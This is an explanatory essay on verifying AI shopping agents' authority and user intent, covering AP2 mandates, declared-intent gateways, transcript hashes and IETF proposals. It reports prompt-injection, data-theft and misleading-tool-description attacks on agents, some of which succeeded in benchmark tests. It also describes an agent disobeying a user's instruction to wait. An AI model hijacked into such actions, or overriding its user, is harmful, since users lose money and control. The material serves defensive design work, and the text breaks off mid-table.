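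| "under $300" | Amount range, in the Payment Mandate | US dollars, at most 29,999 cents |
| The agent's own choice | Expiry time of both mandates | One week |

The limit is 29,999 because AP2 defines this value as a whole number of cents, and "under $300" excludes a purchase at exactly $300. However, the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. An agent that followed the example and wrote 300 would authorise a purchase of at most $3.

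The request left unclear what the spending limit covered. The amount range applies to the final payment, so it covers the racket, the balls and any shipping together. The table doesn't include "a racket and some balls" because AP2 treats constraints on the goods as optional, and this agent has left them out so that it can choose freely.

Now suppose that the agent finds three offers. The user, as before, is buying for a ten-year-old whose lessons begin on Saturday.

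| Offer | Seller | Total | Result of the checks | Does it suit the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult racket, no balls | Tennis Warehouse | $299 | Pass | No |
| Junior racket and practice balls | Tennis Warehouse | $95 | Pass | Yes |
| The same junior set, arriving a day earlier | Another shop | $80 | Fail | Yes, best of the three |

The adult racket passes because the seller is right and the price of 29,900 cents is below the limit of 29,999. The order lacks the balls the user requested, but it still passes because no constraint covers them. If the agent adds a $6 can of balls, the total rises to $305, which exceeds the limit, and the purchase fails.

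The junior set passes for the same reasons as the adult racket. A verifier can distinguish them only by price, and the cheaper purchase isn't always the better one.

The third offer fails because its seller isn't on the list. Refusing it may be right, since people sometimes name a shop because they have a voucher or trust its returns policy. Here the user named the first tennis shop that came to mind and would happily switch. The agent can explain the offer and ask for a new mandate, which is only a short interruption if the user is reachable, but a user on a long flight would miss the better offer.

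Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT, make this kind of request part of the design. An agent acts alone within its granted limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction with a biometric check when the payee is new or the amount is higher. Tight limits then do less damage, because a purchase outside them is sent to the user for approval instead of being refused. However, the user gets more prompts, which brings back the risk of prompt fatigue.

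### Adding the goods to the mandate

The agent can rule out the adult racket by adding AP2's line-item constraint. It makes one entry for the racket and another for the balls, and lists the acceptable product numbers for each. It also has to specify exact quantities, so "some balls" might become one pack of soft practice balls.

To test a cart, let qᵢ be the quantity that entry i requires, and let nⱼ be the quantity of product j in the cart. The software looks for whole numbers xᵢⱼ ≥ 0, where xᵢⱼ is the number of units of product j that it counts towards entry i. The cart passes if it can find values that meet three conditions:

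- xᵢⱼ = 0 whenever product j is not on the list for entry i.
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = qᵢ for every entry, so that the cart fills each entry exactly.
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = nⱼ for every product, so that the cart contains nothing extra.

Checking the entries one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a parent orders rackets for two children. The older child could use model A or model B, but the younger child could use only model A. The cart contains one of each. If the software assigns model A to the older child, only model B remains for the younger one, and the check fails even though the cart is fine. AP2 suggests using maximum flow, a standard method that considers the possible assignments together and finds one that works.

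The mandate's lists contain junior rackets and practice balls, so it rejects the adult racket and accepts the junior one with a pack of balls. It also rejects some reasonable purchases. Adding a second pack of balls fails because the cart then has an extra item. A boxed set with a racket and balls under one product number also fails, because the mandate requires two items and the box counts as one.

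But the improvement depends on the agent putting junior rackets on the list, and the request doesn't mention a child. An agent that asked who the racket was for could write the right list. One that assumed the user was buying for themselves would list adult rackets. The extra constraint would then do harm, because it would forbid the junior set, which the broader mandate allowed, and still permit buying an adult racket.

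Even a wrong list is useful, because the user sees it before signing. "Up to $300 at Tennis Warehouse" gives a parent nothing to object to, but a list of three adult rackets might prompt them to mention the child. The line-item constraint means that products are chosen while the user is still there. It also limits the agent to what is in effect a shortlist the user approved, so the agent can't choose another racket if all three sell out on Thursday. AP2 also lets a merchant require the user to come back and confirm if the merchant is unsure of meeting the user's needs, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product.

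The claim that constraints capture enough intent is strongest for repeat purchases. Someone who wants the same printer cartridge as last time cares about the product, the price, the seller and perhaps the delivery date, and AP2's existing constraint types cover all of these except the delivery date. When someone buys a first racket, the constraints limit how much they can lose on a bad choice, but the agent still has to make a good one.

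### Declared intent for other tasks

Many tasks have no price and no product number. For these, *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), an independent study of authorisation for groups of agents, describes a similar record. At the start of a session, the system creates a signed envelope that states which resources the agent may use, which types of action it may take, and what the session is for. Whoever starts the session declares its purpose in advance, and the model can't alter that declaration.

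Suppose that a user wants an agent to tidy up the introduction to a quarterly report in the projectAlpha directory. The declaration could contain:

- **An objective:** "Tidy up the introduction to the quarterly report."
- **Permitted resources:** everything in the reports folder of projectAlpha.
- **Permitted actions:** reading and writing.
- **Exclusions:** any file or folder with "financials" in its name.
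- **An optional map from actions to resources:** the agent may read the whole folder but write only to the quarterly report.

Exclusions override everything else. The declaration uses name patterns, so this exclusion would also cover a "financials2024" folder added later, which avoids that case of contextual drift. A gateway outside the model compares each proposed action with the permitted patterns and action types. In strict mode, it blocks any action that doesn't match. Two milder modes let the action through but record it, so an organisation can find errors in its declarations before enforcing them.

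Muruaga proves that a declaration of this kind can narrow the agent's scope but never widen it. Let R be the resources and T the types of action in the agent's scope, and let R′ and T′ be those in the declaration. The system accepts a declaration only if R′ ⊆ R and T′ ⊆ T. If an accepted declaration permits an action of type t on resource r, then t ∈ T′ ⊆ T and r ∈ R′ ⊆ R, so the scope permits the action too. The converse doesn't hold, since the scope may include resources that the declaration leaves out. As with Zhu and Wang's certificates, a badly written declaration may stop the agent from finishing its task, but it can't give the agent access to files outside its scope.

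The proof covers only resources and action types. Muruaga's system also bans certain pairs of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company, because together they could leak data. A declaration can lift such a ban if it explicitly authorises both types of action. This exception is sensible because a user may want the agent to send a confidential report to an outside auditor. But it allows a combination that the scope alone would have prohibited, so here declared intent does widen what the agent can do. The effect could be large. When Muruaga removed one pair from the banned list in one benchmark, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. Bans on longer sequences of actions have no such exception.

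Muruaga tested the system against an agent that an attacker fully controls, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Each of the 609 test cases paired a task with an attack and inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step. The declared intent reduced the success rate of destructive attacks, such as deleting files, from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent. For attacks that manipulated records, such as adding a false calendar entry, the rate fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. These reductions are substantial, but the tasks were synthetic and the attacker acted at a fixed point without adapting to the defence.

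Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. Twelve of them created calendar events in sessions where the user's task also involved writing. The gateway could verify that writing was allowed, but couldn't detect that the attacker had prompted these events. Muruaga states that the system doesn't prevent an agent from making a poor choice within both its scope and the declared intent. For the quarterly report, it doesn't test whether an edit serves the written objective.

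The protection also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. These figures are for the whole system, including the banned combinations and the approval rules, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the declaration alone.

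A person or program also has to write the declaration. For the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga had to give a parser keywords for each of the four domains, and he lists the intent check among the safeguards whose strength depends on how completely people configure them. The proof that a declaration can't widen the agent's access to resources holds whether or not the parser interpreted the task correctly.

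## The case for binding the conversation itself

Suppose two customers ask an agent to buy a racket from Tennis Warehouse for under $300. One says the racket is for a ten-year-old, and the other says they play in a league. If the agent writes only the seller and the price limit into the mandate, both customers sign identical mandates. Any check that uses only those constraints must then give both customers the same answer, while a check that also uses the conversation could distinguish between them.

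The main argument for binding the conversation to the agent's authority is that constraints discard the parts of a request that software can't test, including remarks from which any shop assistant would know which racket to fetch. If a record preserves the user's words, an investigator can read them after a purchase goes wrong, which requires only a reliable copy. Software can also compare the words with an action before the agent takes it, but the software has to interpret them and can make mistakes.

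Binding the conversation can help only when the user said more than the constraints express. The user originally asked for a racket and some balls without mentioning a child or a Saturday lesson, so a perfect copy of that request would not have prevented the wrong purchase.

### The request for cool red shoes

The 2025 version of AP2 put a sentence of plain language into the signed record. For purchases made while the user is absent, it defined an Intent Mandate, which the shopping agent wrote and the user signed, typically with a key stored in their device's hardware. AP2's sample mandate contains the description "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and leaves the fields for merchants and product numbers empty. Its other fields require the purchase to be refundable, set an expiry time and let the agent buy without showing the user the cart.

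The sample has no price limit either. Any refundable product would satisfy all of its structured conditions, and only the sentence restricts the agent to shoes. The sample cart in the same documentation would be hard to check against that sentence. It contains one item, "Cool Shoes Max", for $120, with no colour or size. A merchant comparing the cart with the request would have to look up whether the shoes were red and get the customer's size from somewhere else, because the request gives only "my size".

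It is also unclear whether the user signs their own words or the agent's paraphrase. The sample sounds like something a customer would type, but AP2's description of the Intent Mandate lists a "Prompt Playback", defined as the agent's understanding of the user's prompt in natural language. *a2a-ap2*, a code library for adding AP2 to other software, describes the field as an account of the user's intent that the user has confirmed. Both descriptions allow the agent to paraphrase. If a parent asks for "a racket", the agent plays back "a good adult racket", and the parent approves without noticing the change, the parent has signed the agent's misreading, and the original words exist only in the agent company's logs. The Intent Mandate could therefore bind inferred intent while appearing to bind stated intent.

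The roadmap for the 2025 version postponed support for purchases in the user's absence, which were the main purpose of the Intent Mandate. The 2026 version uses open mandates made up of constraints instead of the Intent Mandate, and no longer has a field for the sentence. The agent must still repeat its understanding to the user, but the signed record now contains only the conditions that follow from that understanding.

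A developer can't easily add the user's sentence back as a custom constraint, because AP2 requires deterministic code to test every constraint. A language model could judge whether the shoes are cool, but its judgment can't decide whether a mandate passes. So in a dispute, a merchant can prove which limits the user approved but has to ask the agent's company what the user said.

### What a signed hash of a transcript proves

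A record can bind a whole conversation without containing it. Let m₁, m₂, …, mₙ be the messages in order, and let H be a hash function. Starting from a fixed value h₀, software computes hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ) for each message, where ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The last value, hₙ, depends on every message and on their order. The user's device signs hₙ together with the constraints. Anyone who receives the transcript can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the signed value. Changing "junior" to "adult" in the third message changes h₃ and every hash after it.

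All parties have to encode the text in exactly the same way before hashing it. For example, computers can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but have different hashes, so an honest transcript could fail the check unless the parties agree on which form to use.

A match shows that the transcript is the text behind the signed hash, but not that the agent understood the text or that the transcript was complete. If the agent's company removes the message "check with me before you pay" before computing the hash, the shortened transcript will pass every later test. The user can't detect the omission by looking at the hash, which is an unreadable string of characters, so the device has to compute it from the messages the user saw. The device also has to sign the hash before the agent acts. Otherwise, someone could rewrite the conversation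 to fit the purchase before it is signed.

With those precautions, a transcript hash is useful evidence. Suppose the parent did mention a ten-year-old and the agent bought an adult racket anyway. Judged by the constraints alone, the purchase would look correct. The transcript shows that the agent had the information it needed, and the hash prevents the agent's company from later editing that message out undetected. The same evidence can protect the company if the parent never mentioned a child.

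### Three proposals and the words they bind

Several Internet-Drafts submitted to the IETF propose binding some form of instruction or intent to an agent's authority. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The three below are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards, and they differ considerably in what they bind.

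*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent turns this into a proposed policy and sends it to an authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. By default, the agent leaves out the user's original sentence. The server then shows the user its own version to approve: "Add items under $50 to cart during the Nov 11 promotion", valid until 23:59. When the user clicks to confirm, the server signs a record of the displayed text, the click and the time, and puts it in the token.

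This record is more useful than a bare policy. The example policy only requires that the transaction amount be at most $50. The displayed sentence seems to allow three items at $40 each, but the policy would refuse a $120 transaction. An investigator who has both can see that the server enforced a different rule from the one the user approved. But the record can't show whether "cheap" meant $50 to this user, because it begins after the agent has chosen that limit.

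Liu and colleagues say one purpose of their audit trail is to record what the user originally said, to prevent disputes about whether the user asked for anything. But their sample token doesn't contain the user's original sentence. An agent may include a reference to it, such as a hash, and the server may copy this reference into the token. That would let an investigator verify the sentence if somebody still had a copy. The server couldn't display the sentence from a hash alone, because a hash can't be turned back into text.

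Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, worries about a different party, the operator, which is his term for the company that builds and runs the agent. The operator gives the agent standing instructions and can change them after the user has agreed to use the service. Under Nelson's protocol, the user reviews these instructions and then signs a receipt that contains their hash, the permitted actions, explicit prohibitions and a time window. The receipt goes into a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the agent may not start until the log confirms it. Before each action, a verifier hashes the operator's current instructions and refuses the action if the hash differs from the one in the receipt.

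Suppose a shopping service tells its agent to find the best value for the customer, and a month later tells it to favour shops that pay commission. The new instructions don't match the receipt, so the agent has to stop. Price limits don't provide this protection, but it relies on users understanding an operator's instructions, and it doesn't preserve the user's own request. Nelson also bans natural language from the list of permitted actions, because an entry such as "manage email" doesn't specify a definite set of operations.

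He acknowledges that the protocol leaves a gap between authorised scope and authorised intent. A user who lets an agent write to a calendar may not want it to delete every event. His partial remedy is to run the agent first in a sandbox, with no access to anything real, and record what it tries to use. The user then reads a summary and approves only the access they want. This could reveal that an agent tries to delete events. It helps less with the racket, since buying an adult or a junior racket requires the same access.

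Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, uses "intent" much more narrowly, to mean the action that a token authorises, defined by the name of a tool, the parameters and the service that will carry it out. The token contains a hash of this declaration and lasts for seconds. A verifier hashes the actual call and refuses it if anything has changed. If an attacker misleads the agent after it has obtained a token to buy racket A, the agent can't use that token to buy racket B. But if the agent misread the request at the start and declared the adult racket, the hashes match and the purchase proceeds. Coetzee states that the check does not evaluate whether the declared intent is wise. He ranks differences in how two programs prepare the same data for hashing as the most likely serious failure, because they could let an unauthorised action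 through.

| Proposal | Who signs | What the signature covers | Whose words | Where the text is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The authorisation server | The sentence on the approval screen and the user's click | The system's version of the request | In the token; the original request stays with the agent by default |
| Nelson | The user | Permissions, prohibitions and a hash of the operator's instructions | The operator's | In the published receipt or in separate storage |
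| Coetzee | The token's issuer | A hash of the tool call | Nobody's; it is a structured action | Not in the receipts, which contain only hashes and references |

By default, all three leave the user's own words unsigned. There are good reasons for this, since plain language is ambiguous and often private. But a field with "intent" in its name may not preserve anything the user said.

### Comparing each action with the request

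A preserved conversation is evidence, but it doesn't stop the agent. Zhu and Wang's system, described earlier, interprets the user's request when it arrives and then tests the agent's actions against that interpretation. The user doesn't have to approve a set of constraints for each request. A purchase, or any other action, goes through four stages:

1. A gateway takes the user's message from an authenticated source and derives a certificate from it. The certificate contains a hash of the message, the types of action it justifies, the records or amounts it covers, a confidence level and an expiry time.
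2. The gateway removes tools that the certificate doesn't justify from the list the agent can see. A request for a summary hides the export tool, for example.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares its type, target and size with the certificate.
4. The gateway refuses the call, asks the user for clarification, prepares a draft, runs a preliminary check of the effects, requests confirmation or carries it out.

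Suppose the user asks for a new entry of 23.50 for yesterday. A call with the amount 2350 should fail at the third stage, even though the agent is allowed to create entries. Likewise, a request to delete record 123 doesn't justify deleting record 124.

The third stage checks a call against the inferred intent, but the organisation's standing permissions still limit what the agent can do, so misreading the intent can't give the agent new powers. However, if the program leaves out the amount and the certificate covers entries of any size, the call with 2350 may also pass.

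This happened often in the experiments. Zhu and Wang asked three open-weight language models to write certificates for 55 synthetic tasks. The models identified the type of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the exact resources in only 18 to 58 per cent. A model may correctly classify a request as creating an entry but fail to record which entry or how large it is. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model on resources, also marked 86 per cent of the high-risk requests as suitable for immediate execution. Errors like these are why the gateway doesn't accept such a recommendation from the model alone.

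The main test then ran the models' certificates and proposed actions through the whole system. Of the test's 34 synthetic tasks, 12 were harmless and 22 were ambiguous or contained an attack. Each of the three models attempted every task three times, which gave 306 trials.

| Type of trial | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous request | 198 | 40 unsafe drafts accepted; no unsafe action completed |
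| Harmless request | 108 | None completed without review; 36 became drafts for a person to review |

In 24 of the 40 unsafe cases, the agent inflated an amount and the certificate had no limit precise enough to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the agent to create something when it should not have. The drafts changed no records, but Zhu and Wang count them as failures because a draft takes up a reviewer's time and a tired reviewer may approve it.

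The intent check may not be the reason no unsafe actions were completed. The gateway sits on top of an older system that already turns many changes into drafts. In a separate test with scripted actions instead of language models, that older system also completed no unsafe actions when it ran alone. Zhu and Wang didn't run the language models without the intent check, so their results don't show how much the check contributed.

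The low rate of completed tasks is equally hard to interpret. Of the 108 harmless trials, 67 failed because the agent produced a malformed call, which is a different problem from misjudging what the user wanted. Still, a company could hardly use a system that finished none of its harmless tasks without review. The three models weren't among the strongest available in 2026, and better ones might write valid calls and extract amounts more accurately.

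Zhu and Wang also applied stricter rules to the recorded trials. Requiring properly stated limits reduced the unsafe drafts from 40 to 15, and a further rule reduced them to none. Useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules may work better on those cases than on new ones.

Muruaga's gateway is roughly comparable because it also tested actions against a statement of the task. It too stopped most destructive attacks but reduced the number of tasks completed. The tasks and the measure of failure were different, though, so the results don't establish which gateway makes fewer mistakes. Zhu and Wang identify other closely related systems, including Task Shield, which checks that actions stay aligned with the user's task, and AttriGuard, which tries to determine whether the user's words or some outside text caused a proposed action.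 They don't run either system on their own tasks.

Any system that judges every action also has to keep its false alarms rare. If it wrongly blocks each legitimate action with independent probability q, an agent that needs k actions finishes without interruption with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 2 per cent, a task of 20 actions has only about a 67 per cent chance of finishing uninterrupted. A check that seems accurate on single actions can therefore interrupt a third of longer tasks, and each interruption adds to the prompts that people learn to approve without reading.

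### When the user changes the request

Users can change their request after the agent begins work. While the agent is comparing rackets, a parent might write "actually, it's for my daughter, she's ten" or "forget the limit, just get something good". An agent that keeps working from the first message will disobey the user, and a transcript hash computed before the second message doesn't include that message.

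Zhu and Wang's remedy is to make certificates expire after a set time, after a set number of conversation turns, or once the agent has completed the action. After a certificate expires, the gateway interprets the latest message, asks for clarification or sends the action for review. Their prototype implements only the time limit and leaves the other two conditions for a later version, so it could apply an outdated certificate for a few minutes after the user has changed their mind.

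The latest message may also make little sense alone. "Make it two" could refer to rackets or packs of balls, depending on what came before. An interpreter needs the earlier messages to resolve this, but it also has to recognise which of them the user has withdrawn.

The rule that intent can only narrow authority doesn't prevent a later message from raising a limit. The certificate can't exceed the organisation's standing permissions, but a new certificate can be broader than the last one. If those permissions allow purchases of up to $1,000, a message saying "forget the limit" could raise the limit from $300 to $1,000 without a new signature. Under AP2, the same change requires a new mandate and the user's approval. This extra step inconveniences a parent who wants a better racket, but it can stop a ten-year-old who has picked up the phone from raising the limit.

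With Nelson's receipts, the user can approve one additional action by signing a small receipt that refers to the original. To withdraw permission, the user signs a revocation and publishes it in the log. Nelson recommends that the revocation reach every active verifier within 60 seconds. A harmless action already under way, such as reading a file, may finish, but a destructive one must stop immediately. An agent can complete a checkout in less than a minute, so a user who changes their mind about a purchase may be too late to stop it.

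When a task depends on a choice the user hasn't made yet, Zhu and Wang divide the authority into steps. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the first certificate allows only searching and displaying the results. Once the user has picked a record, the gateway issues a second certificate for deletion. The same method would work well for the racket, as long as the parent is available to choose. One certificate would cover finding suitable models, and another would cover buying the one the parent picks.

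### Text that somebody else wrote

A transcript contains much that the user didn't write, such as web pages, emails, tool outputs and the agent's own replies. A hash protects all of it equally, including an attacker's hidden instruction to buy gift cards. If software then judged actions against the whole transcript, the conversation would seem to support buying the gift cards.

Zhu and Wang therefore derive certificates only from the user's authenticated messages. The agent may read an attachment to plan its work, but an instruction inside it can't authorise anything. If the user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to export all records, the certificate covers a summary and the gateway refuses the export. In a small test based on tasks from other benchmarks, all six trials with injected text ended in clarification or refusal. Misleading tool descriptions were more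 effective and led to an unsafe draft in two of three trials. There were far too few trials to estimate a reliable rate, but the results fit the pattern of the larger test.

The separation is harder to maintain in an ordinary conversation. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I buy the junior set for $95?" and the parent replies, "Yes." Zhu and Wang classify the agent's earlier output as untrusted, so the only trusted text is "Yes," which doesn't identify a purchase. But if the gateway also reads the question, a compromised agent can influence what the answer means. A confirmation screen that names the exact product solves this, because ordinary software can then record both the question and the reply.

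Users also sometimes want another person's text to guide the agent. "Buy whatever her coach recommends in the email" is a sensible request. The system can't carry it out without using the email, but obeying the email gives the coach, or anyone who can imitate the coach, control over the purchase. Zhu and Wang's step-by-step certificates suggest a compromise in which the agent reads the email, proposes a racket and waits for the user to approve it.

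Nelson proposes a check on where an instruction came from. A receipt may list trusted sources, such as the user and verified tools, and the verifier refuses any action whose stated source isn't on the list. In the draft, however, the verifier skips this check if the action has no stated source. The stated source is also only as reliable as the software that attaches it. A language model combines all its input, so it often can't reliably identify which sentence led to a particular action.

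### Who can read the conversation

People tell an agent things they wouldn't tell a shop. The parent might mention a child's age, a school timetable or a medical reason for wanting a light racket. AP2 treats the content of prompts as sensitive information, and its first version already aimed to protect them. That aim is hard to reconcile with an Intent Mandate that could carry the agent's account of a prompt to the merchant and serve as evidence in a dispute.

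Sharing the user's words can also cost the user money. Under the 2026 version of AP2, the price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, so a merchant that doesn't process its own payments need not learn it. A merchant that receives the sentence "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300" does learn the limit, and if it can adjust its prices, it has a reason to offer something for $299.

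Most of the proposals respond by sharing hashes instead of text. Zhu and Wang's certificates are meant to store only limited facts and hashes when a request contains sensitive material, and their audit records don't need the raw text. Liu and colleagues keep the original prompt out of the token, and Nelson lets an operator keep its instructions out of the public log. But a hash protects a short message less than it seems to, because someone who suspects that the message was "Buy the cheapest one" can hash that sentence and check for a match. Random values like those in selective disclosure prevent people from checking guesses this way, as long as the values stay secret. AP2 takes a similar precaution with checkouts by requiring a type of merchant signature that differs each time.

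Selective disclosure would also let a user show the message about the child's age and hide the medical details. But the agent's company might use it to mislead, by showing "buy the $279 racket" and hiding "no, wait" two messages later. If the messages were numbered, whoever settles the dispute could at least see that one was missing and ask for it.

A hash is useful only while somebody still has the text. That is usually the agent's company, which may also be the party under suspicion. The signed hash prevents the company from changing the transcript but not from losing it. A copy on the user's device would remove the dependence on the company, although the user would still have to show the relevant messages to a bank or a shop before either could consider them.

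## The case that intent can only be estimated

Even with a complete transcript, someone has to judge whether a purchase was what the user meant. Bhatia and Neuman argue that this judgement can only be an estimate. They consider calling it verification a category error, because a guess about what someone had in mind is not the kind of fact a receipt can prove.

Their argument concerns the moment just before an action takes effect, when the agent has filled a basket but hasn't paid. If software predicts then that the total will stay under $300, the receipt later shows whether it was right. But a prediction that the user wanted the purchase can't be checked later, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind when making the request.

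Bhatia and Neuman apply this to Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. They accept that its cryptography is sound and that it is not presented as enforcing open-ended instructions. They object to the name, which could lead auditors, regulators and users to believe that a still-open problem has been solved.

People can define intent in several ways, so the argument goes too far in claiming that intent has no formal definition. One definition is the set W of actions that a well-informed user would endorse, but nobody can compute W. Software can work with Zhu and Wang's definition, which uses the content of the request, but the adult racket satisfies it. Definitions that software can check leave out part of what the user cares about, and including that part makes a definition depend on facts nobody can observe. This weaker claim is enough to support Bhatia and Neuman's conclusion.

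Some estimates of intent are still very reliable. If a user asks for a racket and the agent orders a lawnmower, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

### What more cryptography could prove

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two things a signature might prove. Key-holder non-repudiation, which existing tools achieve reliably, means that the holder of a private key can't credibly deny having signed. Intent non-repudiation would mean that a person can't credibly deny having understood and intended the particular result. They write that the gap between the two "cannot be solved by more cryptography", because a language model's reasoning connects the approved task to the final action and leaves no cryptographic record.

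Cryptographers can still prove more about rules. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a proof of concept based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It is meant to tie a particular agent and request to a policy and show that the request satisfies that policy. For example, a shop might learn that $285 is within the user's limit without learning the limit. But the proof covers only the policy as written.

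*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an agent that an attacker has hijacked by prompt injection to steal data from a database the agent is allowed to use. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code is running. While the agent steals the data, the environment correctly confirms that the code is unaltered, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly confirms that the agent has access rights.

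Otsuka and colleagues also use the phrase "category error", but for the assumption that a cryptographically correct system is doing what it should. Their example is an agent whose reasoning someone has corrupted, which is a different problem from an honest agent that buys the wrong racket. Their analysis leaves open whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically, but their conclusion states that nobody can.

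To tie an agent's actions to the user's instruction, Surapani and colleagues suggest having a person review consequential actions or using formal methods to prove that an action falls within the original instruction. If the user approves the exact basket, the signature covers the exact purchase, though the user may have misunderstood it. Formal methods require an instruction precise enough for a proof, so somebody first has to translate the user's request, and misreadings occur in that translation.

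### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some authors offer a mathematical reason why nobody can verify intent. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Shi, Du and colleagues apply the theorem to AI agents in *SoK* (2025), and a formal lemma in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends it to agents that interact with their surroundings.

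The argument rests on the halting problem. No program can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

Shi and colleagues use this to construct an agent instructed to ignore everyone, simulate a program M on an input w, and carry out a forbidden deletion if M ever stops. A perfect safety checker would have to predict whether this agent ever deletes anything, and therefore whether M stops on w. No program can do that for every M and w, so no perfect checker exists.

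The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that inspects an arbitrary agent in advance and predicts what it will do on any input. A verifier checking one proposed payment has a much simpler task, since it only needs to compare 28,500 cents with a limit of 29,999.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives staying within a refund limit as an example of a property that no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs. Yet a refund server can keep every agent within its limit by refusing larger refunds, without predicting what the agent will do. Rice's theorem, which makes such properties undecidable, applies to following rules as much as to following intent, so it can't explain why software can check the first but only estimate the second.

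Shi and colleagues argue that software checking each action in context would have to predict everything the agent does next, because a harmless step, such as listing files, may prepare for a harmful one, such as deleting them. But the checker can allow the listing and refuse the deletion when the agent proposes it. It can also take earlier steps into account, as Muruaga's gateway does when it blocks certain pairs of actions.

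The objection is strongest for an early step that is irreversible and makes sense only if later steps go well, such as paying a deposit on a flat. Whether to pay depends on a forecast, but the forecast is uncertain because the landlord's behaviour is hard to predict, which has little to do with undecidability.

Rice's theorem also requires a definite property, so it doesn't apply to intent if intent has no formal definition. Bhatia and Neuman state that their claim doesn't rest on the theorem.

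*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for US government AI agents that pass work to one another. Six of its seven guarantees are deterministic. The other is that each subtask preserves the original user's intent, which the system checks with keyword filters and a language model that looks for contradictions. Patil argues that no deterministic method can classify intent in ordinary language without some errors, and uses Rice's theorem as an analogy for this, not as a formal proof of it.

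Patil's measurements are better evidence of how hard the task is in practice. Without special training, the model caught only 1.7 per cent of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 examples of government delegation, it caught 88.3 per cent. In a separate stress test with carefully reworded attacks, 20 of 23 passed the intent check. The other six guarantees are designed to limit an attacker who passes that check to permitted calls and types of output. Patil used a small model, and a stronger one would probably catch more, so the results don't show how accurate an estimate of intent could become.

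### Asking the user afterwards

A company that can't observe intent could still ask users about it. A user who receives the racket could press a button to accept or reject it, and after thousands of purchases the company would know how often its agent gets things right. Bhatia and Neuman reply that such feedback measures what users will tolerate, which can differ from what they wanted.

Regret can make a good purchase look bad. A parent gets exactly the racket they wanted, the child gives up tennis after two lessons, and the parent rejects the purchase. Complacency has the opposite effect. Another parent finds the racket a little heavy but keeps it because returning it means a trip to the post office, and the company records a success.

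Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction to wait and buys concert tickets at once. The user will probably be delighted if the concert sells out that evening, but will complain about the same decision if the price halves.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of purchases that fit what users wanted, a the probability that a user accepts a fitting purchase, and b the probability that a user accepts one that doesn't fit. The acceptance rate is then

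r = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose users accept 98 per cent of the purchases that fit what they wanted (a) and 60 per cent of those that don't (b), because returns are a nuisance. If 80 per cent of purchases fit, users accept about 90 per cent overall. The overall rate would be the same if about 90 per cent of purchases fitted and users accepted only 20 per cent of the others. The company therefore can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether it has a mediocre agent and tolerant customers or a better agent and more demanding customers.

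The company could improve the evidence by showing the basket to a random sample of users before the agent pays, when the outcome can't yet influence their answers. To measure complacency, it could include some baskets it knows are wrong and count how many users accept them. But it can be sure only about crude errors, such as the wrong shop, and users who notice those may still miss an unsuitable racket.

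### Two results and a threshold

Bhatia and Neuman would report the pass or fail on the rules separately from the estimate of intent, which they call an intent-fidelity score. For the adult racket at $285, a report might read "rules passed; estimated fit 55 per cent". They answer the objection that this merely relabels the problem by saying that it lets the user see the uncertainty. That helps if the user is available to read the report, but if the user is on a flight, software has to handle the score without them.

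Shi and colleagues offer a formula for this decision. They multiply trust in the information behind a proposed action by trust in the agent's plan, and divide the product by the action's risk. If the ratio is high, the agent acts. If it is intermediate, the agent asks the user, and if it is low, the system blocks the action. Surapani and colleagues add that risk scores must not replace fixed rules. If a policy forbids sending personal data outside the company without approval, the agent needs that approval even when it is confident.

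Bhatia and Neuman accept the structure of the formula but note that Shi and colleagues don't specify how to set the cutoffs. The ratio also has no natural unit. If a developer halves every risk rating, every ratio doubles, so a cutoff chosen for one product can't be carried over to another.

Shi and colleagues count irreversibility as one of three factors in risk. Bhatia and Neuman want it to be the main one, because it determines whether a mistake has any remedy. To see what this implies, let p be the probability that an action fits what the user wants. Let L be the loss that remains after any refund if it doesn't fit, and let c be the cost of interrupting the user with a question. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, so it is cheaper than asking when

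p > 1 − c/L.

If an interruption costs the user $2 worth of time and annoyance, the thresholds are:

| Action | Loss that remains if it is wrong | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
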